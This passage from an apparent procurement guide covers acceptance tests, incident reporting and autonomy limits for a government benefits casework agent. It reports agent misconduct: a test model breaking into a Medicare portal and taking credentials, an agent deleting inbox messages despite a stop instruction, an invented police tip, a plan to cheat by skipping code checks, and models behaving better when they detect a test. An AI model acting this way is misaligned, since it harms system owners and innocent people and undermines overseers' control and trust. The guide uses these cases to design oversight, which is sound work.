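Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of its research would be valuable to rivals. That reason is much weaker for a casework agent, because the agency can find out how often the agent sends the wrong deadline without knowing how the developer trained the model. The contract could therefore require the assessor to send its full report straight to the agency, and let the integrator correct facts and add comments but not veto the report. The agency could then publish the version tested, the number of runs,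 the failures and the pass marks, while keeping claimants' details and the letters secret. Other agencies should be able to see the confidential report too, so that they don't each pay to discover the same fault.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that this "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes. Cotra raises the related worry that it is hard to tell whether a developer's training has simply taught its models to do well on the tests companies report. Both problems would make a clean result look better than it is, and more runs would not reduce either one, so 60,000 clean runs could be as misleading as 300.

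The agency can make it harder for the agent to recognise a test. Real old letters, with their coffee stains and missing pages, are more convincing than invented ones. The agency should disguise the names in them, but avoid obvious placeholders such as "Jane Test" at "1 Example Street". The dates in the letters should match the date on the test system.

The agency can also check the acceptance test against live work. During the first month of that work, caseworkers could mark 3,000 finished cases by the same rules as the test. If they find errors in more than 26 cases, the test was too optimistic, either because the agent recognised it as a test or because the letters had changed. The contract should treat acceptance as provisional until this comparison is complete, so that the agency doesn't pay in full before it knows the result. The check costs another $30,000, and caseworkers can correct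 any mistakes they find, since the cases are real.

The comparison would miss an agent that misbehaves only in rare circumstances. A technical limit, such as an account without permission to stop payments, protects against this better than a test does.

### Tests that leak or go out of date

Each use of a secret test makes it less secret. If the casework agent relies on a hosted model, every test letter passes through the host's servers. The contract should therefore forbid the integrator, the developer and the host from keeping the letters or training on them. This gives the agency a remedy if it discovers a leak, though it will not prevent every leak.

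Benefits agencies can refresh their tests more easily than most, because claimants send them new letters every day. The agency could replace a third of its test letters each quarter and keep the rest for comparison with earlier results. If the agent does much better on the old letters than on the new ones, the old ones have probably leaked. The correct answers also need updating, since a change in the law can make last year's deadline wrong.

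Hijacking attacks go out of date faster than letters do, as the jump from 11% to 81% showed, and a fixed list of them would be outdated before the contract was a year old. The clause should instead specify how much effort the attackers put in, such as two skilled people working for two weeks with full knowledge of the scaffold, and let them choose the attacks.

### The cost to small vendors

A small firm may be unable to pay for 3,000 marked cases, an independent assessor and a replica of the agency's systems. If bidders must pay for all of this before they know whether they have won, soon only large firms will bid. The agency can avoid most of the problem by supplying the letters, the test system and the caseworkers, and charging the supplier only for repeat tests after a failure. It needs these anyway to compare bids fairly.

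Smaller contracts can also use smaller tests if the agent only sorts files. An agent that handles 2,000 cases a month and passes a 300-case test without an error could still mishandle 20 cases a month, the same number as the large agent after a 3,000-case test. Marking the smaller test would cost $3,000. But each claimant would face ten times the risk, and losing a benefit does a person as much harm at a small agency as at a large one. Where a mistake could cost somebody their income, a small agency should either share a full test with other agencies that use the same agent or buy an agent with fewer powers.

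## Writing the incident-reporting requirement

An incident-reporting clause sets out which events a supplier must report, how quickly and to whom. A contract needs one even if the agent has passed its acceptance test, because the integrator or the model's developer may learn of a fault long before a claimant complains. A 2026 breach of an Australian government website is a good test of the wording, because the main dates are public and the warning took a long time to reach the people who needed it.

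### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. According to the company's account, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model had trouble finding the figure and discovered a way into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It ran commands, took internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

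Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave parliament in November. The agent got in at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time (still 18 June in California, the date some accounts give). OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

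| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had no record of the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knew but had not told the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The agency had the email but senior officials did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the 29 days. Shortening the 54 days would have required OpenAI to search its logs sooner, and shortening the nine days would have required the email to go to someone who recognised its importance.

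### Whose agents the clause covers

The agent in the Medicare case was an internal OpenAI model working on a research task, not a service provided to the agency. A clause limited to "the contracted service" would not have required a report, however short its deadline.

A wider clause could cover any agent that the supplier or its subcontractors run, for any purpose, if it enters or tries to enter the buyer's systems without authorisation. The duty would cover only what the agent did to the buyer's systems, so developers who may object to disclosing their internal research could comply without explaining how they train their models. In Europe, this duty would also be easier to link to the subject matter of the contract than a duty to report every misstep by every agent the developer runs.

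Even the wider clause binds only a company that has signed it or accepted it through flowdown. OpenAI launched a programme in Australia in December 2025 to support AI infrastructure and train workers (OpenAI, 2025), but it is not clear whether the company held any Australian government contract in June 2026. If it held none, no procurement clause could have helped.

The benefits agency has the same problem one step down the chain. If an internal agent of the developer broke into the agency's website, the integrator would not know. The integrator could try to pass the reporting duty to the developer, but a developer with billions of dollars in revenue may refuse it for one $3 million contract. It would be better to put this duty in a government-wide agreement that the developer signs, which can protect every public body at once. OpenAI's August review found activity on the websites of two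 federal bodies and two state ones. By early October the company had given notice of a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

### What counts as an incident

If every error by the casework agent counted as an incident, the integrator would have to write 120 reports a month. At two hours each, they would take 240 hours, and the agency would soon stop reading them. But if the supplier reports only the errors it considers serious, the agency may receive no reports.

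OpenAI's conduct that summer shows how much disclosure depends on how the supplier classifies an incident. In July its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI treated this as a security incident and disclosed it publicly the next day, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. In the same statement, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and written about it in research publications. It was still notifying parties that its models had affected "in less significant ways". The Australian agency, which learned of its breach 29 days after OpenAI had documented it, presumably fell into that group.

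Public definitions don't settle what counts as an incident either. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm). OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) classed a flaw in a ChatGPT agent as an incident, although nobody had confirmed an attack that used it. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) covered agents that did gain unauthorised access to other companies, but classed the event as a hazard on the grounds that no direct harm had occurred yet. The monitor works from news articles and does not express the OECD's official views. Still, a supplier could defend either label in good faith, and a contract that refers only to "AI incidents" leaves it free to choose.

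A contract can instead list the events. For the casework agent, an incident could be any event in which the agent:

- opens, changes or sends something without authorisation;
- does something that could cost a person money, rights, privacy or safety, even if its permissions allowed it;
- gives a false account of its own work; or
- keeps working after a stop order.

The second item covers the claimant whose address the agent changed because she was visiting her sister, and the 200 letters with the wrong appeal deadline. It also covers harm that involves no break-in. Bot Mutiny notes that in a test Anthropic disclosed in October, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Because the model used a police tip form, a definition limited to security breaches might miss the event, even though the tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person. The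 police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Suppose 115 of the casework agent's 120 monthly errors are trivial and five could hurt a claimant. The integrator would report the five individually, which takes about ten hours, and put the rest in a monthly list. If ten or more trivial errors share a cause, they should count as one incident, because the cause may do more damage next time.

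### Near misses and doubtful cases

A near miss is an event that a technical limit, an alert employee or luck kept from becoming an incident. OpenAI's account of the four Australian bodies, as Gibson quotes it, includes at least one near miss, and the other events can be hard to classify.

| Body | What OpenAI's agents did | Class under the definition above |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Gained non-public access, took files and credentials, wrote files | Incident |
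| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and aggregate survey statistics | Incident unless the department says that it allowed the access |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Sent requests through a public tool, which returned settings and operational logs | Incident unless the bureau says that it allowed the access |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Failed to get past access controls; downloaded material that appears to be public | Near miss |

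OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the Victorian information should have been accessible, since this depended on the health agency's access policies. That is fair, and it is why the supplier should not decide alone whether access was authorised. The clause can treat access as unauthorised until the system's owner says otherwise. The owner may well reply that the data was public, and one email is enough to confirm that.

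Near misses are worth collecting because they often precede serious incidents. Information Age describes how the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to the Medicare portal. OpenAI also had warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by the 16th of that month, most of them from May or June. A customer that had seen the early cases as they happened could have tightened its agents' permissions before July.

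But most near misses are routine. If the casework agent tries to open a closed case 30 times a month and the database refuses each time, the integrator can add the blocked attempts to the monthly list, with a count for each type, instead of sending 30 urgent reports. The integrator should report a near miss as quickly as an incident if the agent tried to get round a control after the system had refused it, or if only luck prevented serious harm. Near-miss reports help to prevent later incidents, but they cannot replace technical limits, because no report would have come in time to stop an agent that moved straight from one website to the next.

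### When the clock starts

The table applies three versions of a 72-hour deadline to the Medicare dates, on the assumption that the clause covered internal agents and that OpenAI had signed it.

| Clause | Latest date for the report | Days before the actual email |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours from the event | 22 June | 80 |
| 72 hours from discovery | 15 August | 26 |
| Weekly log search, then 72 hours | 29 June | 73 |

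OpenAI would have missed a deadline that runs from the event, apparently the strictest kind, seven weeks before it had any record of the breach. A careful supplier will refuse such a term or charge for the risk. The term is reasonable only for events the software detects itself, such as a blocked attempt to stop a payment, because the log can send an alert within seconds.

Most reporting rules, including the Pentagon's 72-hour rule for cyber incidents, count the deadline from when an incident is discovered. This is fair to suppliers but rewards those that do not look for incidents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have waited until 15 August, 57 days after the event, to report it and still met the deadline.

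The requirement should also define "discovery". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI wanted to give agencies a detailed account after it had finished investigating, and now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A supplier that takes discovery to mean the end of its investigation can delay reporting for weeks. The reporting period should start when any employee, subcontractor or automatic alert first gives the supplier reason to suspect an incident.

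Mentioning subcontractors in the requirement keeps the reporting deadlines from running one after another. If the developer has 72 hours to tell the integrator, and the integrator then has 72 hours to tell the agency, the agency may not learn of an incident for six days. The developer should notify the agency at the same time as the integrator.

Requiring the supplier to search the logs closes most of the remaining gap. Under the third clause, the supplier must search for unauthorised access at least once a week, and skipping a search is itself a breach of contract. The date in the table assumes the search would have found the Medicare breach, which is not certain. OpenAI's retrospective review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and the company put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny. Few buyers could persuade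 a developer to spend that much for them.

Searching the casework agent's logs is far cheaper. The agent takes about 28,000 actions a week, and a simple program can compare each one with the list of permitted actions. Wrong deadlines are harder to find, because a letter with the wrong date looks like any other. If caseworkers check 100 randomly chosen letters a week at $10 a letter, the checks cost the agency or the integrator $52,000 a year, less than 2% of the contract's value. If a fault affects one letter in a hundred, the caseworkers have about a 63% chance of finding it in the first week and 87% by the end of the second.

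### The deadline and the first report

A 72-hour reporting deadline is too long if the agent is still running. The casework agent handles about 900 cases a day, so a fault in 1% of cases would affect 27 more claimants over three working days. The supplier should first stop the faulty function and then telephone the agency. A four-hour deadline is reasonable if the agent is still running or its credentials still work, and 24 hours is enough for most other incidents.

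The first report should ask for very little, because a supplier knows little after a few hours.

| Report | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | 24 hours after first suspicion, or four hours if the agent could still do harm | What the agent did, when, and to which system; whether it has stopped; whom to call |
| Second report | 72 hours after the first notice | People and records affected; model version, scaffold release, tools and credentials; what is still unknown |
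| Correction | 24 hours after the supplier learns that a statement was wrong | The old statement, the new one and what the agency should do |
| Final report | 30 days after the first notice | Cause, how the supplier found it, similar cases in the logs, repairs and new test results |

The correction has its own deadline because first reports are often wrong. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that its review had "found no evidence" that the model accessed credentials. Its public statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia*, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The first statement may have been honest when OpenAI wrote it. But the agency has to replace exposed credentials before someone else can use them, and it would not hurry to do so after reading that there was no evidence the model had accessed any.

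*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a framework for the causes of agent incidents and the information investigators need. Two items from the paper, the tools the agent used and its written reasoning, belong in the second and final reports. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with remote access to a user's computer changed the system until the computer no longer worked, and a record of the conversation alone would not explain that. Written reasoning is the notes that many models produce as they plan. In a test of an OpenAI agent, these notes revealed a plan to cheat by skipping some of the checks on its code.

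Such notes are more useful as clues than as proof, and a developer may refuse to hand them over because rivals could learn from them. The agency could settle for the right to read them on the developer's premises, provided the developer gives it the full list of actions.

### A named recipient who answers

Services Australia has a 24-hour cyber security operations centre, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. They found the email on 11 September but did not start checking whether the vulnerability was real until after the weekend. They confirmed it on 15 September, according to Information Age. OpenAI's email had offered a briefing, but the agency did not contact the company for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny.

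The wording of the email probably contributed to the delay. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff treated the message like an ordinary tip about a weakness in a website. They might have reacted differently if OpenAI had said in the first line that its agent had already broken in.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), concludes that the government's existing procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the event was new or important, so they did not consider its wider consequences early on.

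A contract can prevent much of this with a page of contact details. It should name a role that is staffed day and night, give a telephone number and a backup, and require the supplier to keep calling until a person confirms receipt. The form should begin by stating plainly that an AI agent acted without authorisation. A named employee of the supplier should sign it and answer for its accuracy, especially since OpenAI reportedly used AI to help write the email to Services Australia.

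The agency has to accept duties too. In the benefits case, the person on call should tell the head of the benefits programme and the security team the same day, and speak to the supplier within 24 hours. A supplier that reports on time should not lose money because the agency failed to act on the report.

### Keeping the logs

The breach was 84 days old when Services Australia read the email. If either side had deleted its logs after 30 or 60 days, nobody could have checked OpenAI's account of it. The casework contract should require the integrator to keep a record of every action for at least a year. That is about 1.4 million records, which at ten kilobytes each would take up about 14 gigabytes and be inexpensive to store.

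When an incident occurs, the supplier should suspend all routine deletion and save the model version, the system prompt, and the agent's memory and permissions. Otherwise an engineer may fix the fault within an hour and erase the evidence of its cause.

Privacy promises can conflict with this duty. Bot Mutiny reports that at an Australian parliamentary hearing in October, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems in hundreds of millions of its transcripts. But he could not say whether customers had used Claude on such systems, and cited the company's "zero data retention" policy. Many public buyers would want that policy because it keeps claimants' medical letters off the developer's servers, but it also means the developer cannot search for incidents afterwards. An agency that chooses it should store the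 complete logs on its own systems and make the integrator responsible for searching them.

### Confidentiality

Both sides have good reasons to keep a new incident quiet for a while. A description of the flaw in the Medicare portal would have helped attackers until the agency fixed it, and a report about the casework agent may contain claimants' illnesses and debts. The Australian documents also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

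The contract can forbid public statements until the agency has repaired the weakness, but for no more than, say, 14 days without a written extension. Even during that period, claimants need to know at once if a deadline in their letter was wrong, and other agencies using the same agent need the technical facts so they can check their own logs. After the 14 days, the agency should publish a short account with personal details and security secrets removed.

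A supplier should not count on permanent secrecy in any case. The Australian emails became public because a senator asked for them.

### Protection for prompt reporters

A supplier's lawyers may advise it to write as little as possible, because a candid report can become evidence in a lawsuit. Badly designed penalties give it another reason to stay silent. If the contract deducts $10,000 for every incident, and the integrator thinks the agency has a 30% chance of discovering one that it conceals, reporting costs $10,000 and silence costs $3,000 on average. If the contract instead deducts nothing for a promptly reported incident and $50,000 for a concealed one that the agency discovers, silence costs $15,000 on average, and the integrator has a reason to report.

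The protection should cover the report but still let the agency challenge the underlying conduct. The agency could promise not to deduct money or end the contract merely because a supplier filed a timely report, much as under the Pentagon's rules a report is not by itself evidence of poor security. It could still act on anything it can prove from the logs, such as the integrator having switched off a required control. A supplier that reports the same fault every month without repairing it should lose the protection.

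No contract can protect a supplier from prosecutors, regulators or claimants. Australia's review recommends that the government explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, "analogous to existing Limited Use protections", which restrict how agencies may use what a company tells them about a cyber incident. But Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the same review also recommends that officials consider a criminal offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because he thinks fines are too small to matter to such wealthy firms.

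The two proposals can work together if the law punishes carelessness and concealment but does not let prosecutors base their case on the report itself. If the government introduces the offence without this protection, a company will probably write to its lawyers before it writes an incident report.

### Australia's response and the duties in law

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents that agents cause. The fourth covers near misses and protections for people who report them. Others concern closer exchange with AI developers, changes to criminal law, AI training for agency staff and having fewer government systems reachable from the public internet. The government published the list of recommendations that day and the full report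 later.

On 18 September, before the public knew of the breach, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) noted that the proposed national standards for AI companies already included compulsory incident reporting.

The government also plans an AI safety regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties" on companies that do not notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. The law has not yet changed, because the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). OpenAI has promised to notify any further affected parties "promptly and directly" but has given no deadline.

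A benefits agency needs its own incident-reporting clause even where a statute requires reports. Statutes can cover developers that sell nothing to the government, and legislatures elsewhere have passed some, including the EU AI Act's rule on serious incidents, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. But a law can require a report to a regulator without ensuring that the affected agency hears in time to warn its claimants. Rules for the most advanced models may also leave out the integrator, although its scaffold could be what put the wrong deadline in the letters. Australian lawmakers are still deciding what "rapidly" means, but an agency can require reports within 24 hours in a contract now.

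Suppliers reasonably complain that one event may require several reports. The activity OpenAI found in August affected bodies of three governments, and each could have had its own form and deadline. The agency can reduce the burden by accepting a copy of any report the supplier has already written for a regulator, with the missing details added. It should keep its own deadline if the regulator's is later, because a claimant given the wrong appeal date may have only a few days left to appeal.

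## Writing the limits on autonomy

A limit on autonomy can prevent an agent from doing something wrong, rather than documenting it afterward as an incident report does. Most model clauses express this limit only with a phrase such as "human oversight", which a supplier could arguably satisfy by having one employee look briefly at a dashboard each morning. A verifiable term states which actions the agent may take alone, which need a named person's approval, and which the software blocks.

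The contract should require limits on the agent to be built into the software around the model, where they hold whatever the model outputs. Instructions alone are not enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher instructed an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the model's input, and the agent was still able to delete messages.

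### What six national cyber agencies recommend

On 1 May 2026, as CISA (2026) announced, six cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published joint advice on agents. The document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), sorts the risks into five groups:

- privilege, where an agent has more access than its job needs or someone else uses its identity;
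- design and configuration, where the set-up is insecure, for example because the system checks permissions once at start-up and never again;
- behaviour, where the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, misreports its work or obeys an attacker;
- structure, where an error spreads through connected agents and tools; and
- accountability, where nobody can work out afterwards what caused a result.

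One of the agencies' scenarios shows why permissions matter. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. A better model might have refused, but if the agent's account had lacked permission to change the logs, they would have been protected whichever model the company used.

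The agencies' main advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise organisations to consider whether a repetitive process could be simplified or dropped instead. The casework agent reads medical letters and can cost people money, so using it would go against this advice. A benefits agency that followed the advice would start with an agent that sorts letters and drafts replies for caseworkers to send.

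The agencies want vendors to test agents in an isolated environment, have specialists attack them before release, provide readable logs by default and include a way to return to an earlier version. A vendor should restrict the agent to an approved list of tools and set it to stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. The designer or operator, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

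The advice leaves the numbers to the buyer. "Rate-limit components" is sensible, but an integrator cannot price it or be held to it until the buyer chooses a rate. Some recommendations, such as requiring fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged request, would be a lot to ask of a small firm. A buyer should choose the recommendations that matter for its own agent.

### Limits that somebody can test

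The table turns the main recommendations into terms for the invented casework agent.

| Limit | Term in the contract | What would show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and data | Four named tools; incoming letters and open cases only | The system refuses a tester's request for any other tool or a closed case |
| Credentials | Each opens one case and expires after 15 minutes | An expired credential fails when a tester tries it |
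| Approval gates | Three classes of action wait for a named caseworker | Each such action in the log follows an approval of exactly the same content |
| Volume | At most 1,200 letters a day | In a test, letter 1,201 does not go out |
| Spending | At most $1,000 a day in model charges | The agent pauses at the limit and alerts the agency |
| Unattended running | Four hours or 3,000 actions | The log shows a pause and a person's check of a sample |
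| Own permissions | The agent cannot change them, create accounts or start other agents | A weekly comparison finds no difference between live permissions and the contract |
| Logs | Separate software records every action on the agency's own storage | A caseworker can reconstruct 20 random actions from the log alone |
| Stopping | Agency staff can cut off all access within ten seconds | The agent passes a drill every quarter |

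The list of tools needs a rule for anything not on it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the software blocks prohibited actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. In a government contract, blocking the rest is safer, because individual approvals can gradually give the agent new powers without the contract amendment and tests that a new tool should require.

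Short-lived credentials limit the damage if somebody steals one or the agent does something it shouldn't. A credential that opens one case for 15 minutes is much less dangerous than one that opens every case for a year. The system should also check the agent's authority at each request, since a permission may no longer be right a few hours after it was granted.

An agent can widen permissions without bad intent. In an example from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a company employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check blocked it. If the casework agent has no right to grant access, the same mistake produces only an error message.

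Caps matter most when a fault repeats. The casework agent sends about 950 letters each working day, so a cap of 1,200 leaves room for a busy Monday but stops a faulty agent from writing to every claimant. The spending cap covers usage-based charges, which an agent stuck in a loop could run up overnight. An agent that buys things needs a daily total as well as a limit per purchase, because many small purchases add up.

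A right to stop the agent is of little use without a response time. The casework agent takes about 675 actions an hour during the working day. If the agency had to telephone the integrator and wait an hour, the agent would send more than a hundred further letters. With a ten-second response time, it would take about two more actions. The surest method is for the agency to cancel the agent's credentials itself, because this does not depend on the agent following a stop command. Bristows also advises buyers to settle what support the supplier must give during an incident and what happens if a control fails. When the approval system is down, gated actions should wait.

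Some duties cannot become automatic limits. Under Koch and Wellbrock's practical test, software can enforce a rule live if it can detect the action in advance, apply a clear criterion and intervene in time. The rule "No letter to an address outside the case file" meets this test, but people have to argue about what "Treat claimants fairly" means, so that duty belongs in a periodic review of past cases.

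Koch and Wellbrock also list what a log needs for each action that changes something. For a changed address, the entry would hold:

- the account the agent used and what that account was allowed to do;
- the rule that applied and its version;
- the old address;
- the new address and the exact command;
- who approved the change, or why nobody had to;
- the transaction number in the records system; and
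- a link to the other steps in the case.

A typical failure is a log entry that records an approval but not who gave it. The agency would know that somebody had agreed to stop a claimant's payment, but could not ask that person why. The agent should not be able to write to the log, because the log is needed partly to check the agent's own account of its work.

### Sorting the agent's 120,000 actions

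At 30 seconds each, approving all 120,000 monthly actions would take 1,000 hours, or nearly seven full-time staff working 150 hours a month. Half of that time would be spent approving requests to open a letter or a case file. At $60 an hour, the approvals would cost $720,000 a year, almost a quarter of the value of the $3 million contract.

An action class is a group of actions that the contract treats alike. The agency can sort actions into classes by how much harm a mistake could do and how easily staff could undo it.

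| Action class | Actions a month | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read letters and open case files | 60,000 | The agent acts alone |
| Write case notes and draft replies | 33,000 | The agent acts alone; caseworkers check a sample |
| Send routine replies, such as a request for a missing form | 18,000 | Letters wait two hours before they go out; caseworkers check a sample |
| Change a phone number or email address | 4,200 | The agent acts alone; the system keeps the old entry |
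| Send a letter that states an appeal deadline | 3,000 | A caseworker approves |
| Change a postal address | 1,200 | A caseworker approves |
| Propose stopping a payment | 600 | A caseworker approves |
| Stop a payment, delete a record or change permissions | 0 | The system refuses |

The three gated classes contain 4,800 actions, or 4% of the total. At three minutes each, they take 240 hours a month, which is less than two full-time staff would work and costs about $173,000 a year. The agency could cut this further by removing the need for a decision. If ordinary software calculated the appeal deadlines, the first gated class would disappear and the work would fall to 90 hours a month.

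The share of actions worth gating depends heavily on the job. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models appeared irreversible. Anthropic gave an email to a customer as an example. By that standard, the casework agent's 21,000 monthly letters are irreversible too, and they make up 17.5% of its actions, more than twenty times the share in Anthropic's sample. Almost half of that sample was software engineering, where programmers can usually undo a bad edit, so a public buyer should not assume that its own agent's share will be as low.

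The table works only if most of its rows allow or forbid an action in advance. Yan asked 35 people without software backgrounds to set standing rules for an agent that could spend money, send messages, delete things and read private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. That postponed most decisions until the agent was about to act, and they then approved two-thirds of the requests that went beyond the task. A committee of cautious officials might easily fill in a contract table the same way.

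Requiring more approvals can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then tires. Sending every action to this reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions were sent. The result follows from the assumption about tiredness, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't prove that real reviewers behave this way.

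### How often people catch a bad request

Three experiments in 2026 measured what people do when an agent asks for permission.

| Experiment | Who decided | How common bad requests were | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | Half of all requests | 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues, improved screen | 20 volunteers | Half of all requests | 24% |
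| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people without software backgrounds | 7 of 18 requests | 40% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One in a work session | 86% |

The last row comes from Anthropic's study of coding agents. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know the study was measuring whether they would refuse it, and only 143 of the 1,053 testers did. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% refused after 50 or more earlier requests.

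Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it published the result to explain why an automated check would replace manual approval as its default. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than someone protecting real files. Still, the result fits the company's figures from normal use, where people approve 97% of requests.

The rarity of bad requests probably explains much of the difference between the experiments. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), half of the requests were bad, and a reviewer who sees that many soon learns to look closely. The casework agent gets about one action in a thousand wrong, so a caseworker who approved 3,000 actions a month would see about three real errors and would have good reason to expect the next request to be fine.

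At that rate, the 4,800 gated actions contain about five errors a month. Caseworkers who performed like Anthropic's testers would stop fewer than one, at a cost of about $22,000 in staff time per prevented error. If they did as well as the volunteers with the improved screen, they would stop between three and four, at about $4,000 each. Those amounts may be reasonable for preventing a wrongly stopped payment, which could cause somebody to lose their home, but they are high for preventing a letter from going to an old address.

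A chatbot's wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced caseworkers. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles on the rules for food assistance. Some saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong. On the easy questions, where caseworkers without a chatbot did best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. The caseworkers had four years of experience on average, and many would presumably have answered those questions correctly without the suggestion.

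The same caseworkers also ignored good advice. On the hardest questions they scored 65% with a chatbot that was always right, though they could have scored 100% by copying it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found similar independence in transcripts of real case discussions, where child welfare workers disregarded middling risk scores and paid attention mainly to very high or very low ones. People may accept a wrong proposal and reject a right one, and an agency can learn how often its own staff do either only by measuring it.

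### Writing a better approval gate

The contract can specify what the approver sees. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, an agent may send an auditor only summary totals. It asks to send a file called report.csv, which looks harmless, but several steps earlier it copied raw invoice data into that file. The improved approval screen repeats the original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and states in one sentence where the contents came from. A separate recorder supplies these facts, so the agent cannot make its request look better than it is.

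For the casework agent, the screen for an address change should show the claimant's letter beside the old and new addresses. The caseworker could then see that the claimant is only visiting her sister. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) illustrates what can happen without such information. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of these, the prompt had shown a command without explaining its effect, and in 80 the users had let the agent act without asking for approval.

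A better screen takes longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with Hossain and colleagues' improved screen and 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt, so 30 seconds is a realistic minimum for even a simple action. Volunteers with the improved screen also refused 14% of legitimate requests, compared with 8% for those with the ordinary prompt. An unnecessary refusal delays a claimant who is waiting for a letter. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, since a plain list of the agent's steps did nearly as well. The study was too small to show that the neater layout helped.

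Asking people to approve larger decisions also helps. Anthropic's users rejected only 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. People evidently do read plans, though they may reject one because they dislike it rather than because they spotted a danger. A caseworker could approve the outcome of a whole case, with the proposed letter and address change on one screen, instead of approving each one separately.

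The approver should be able to correct a proposal as well as accept or refuse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control to a person who changes the details before the action goes ahead. For appeal deadlines, the agency could go further and have the caseworker enter the date before seeing the agent's, so that a wrong suggestion could not influence the answer. Software would then compare the two dates and flag any difference.

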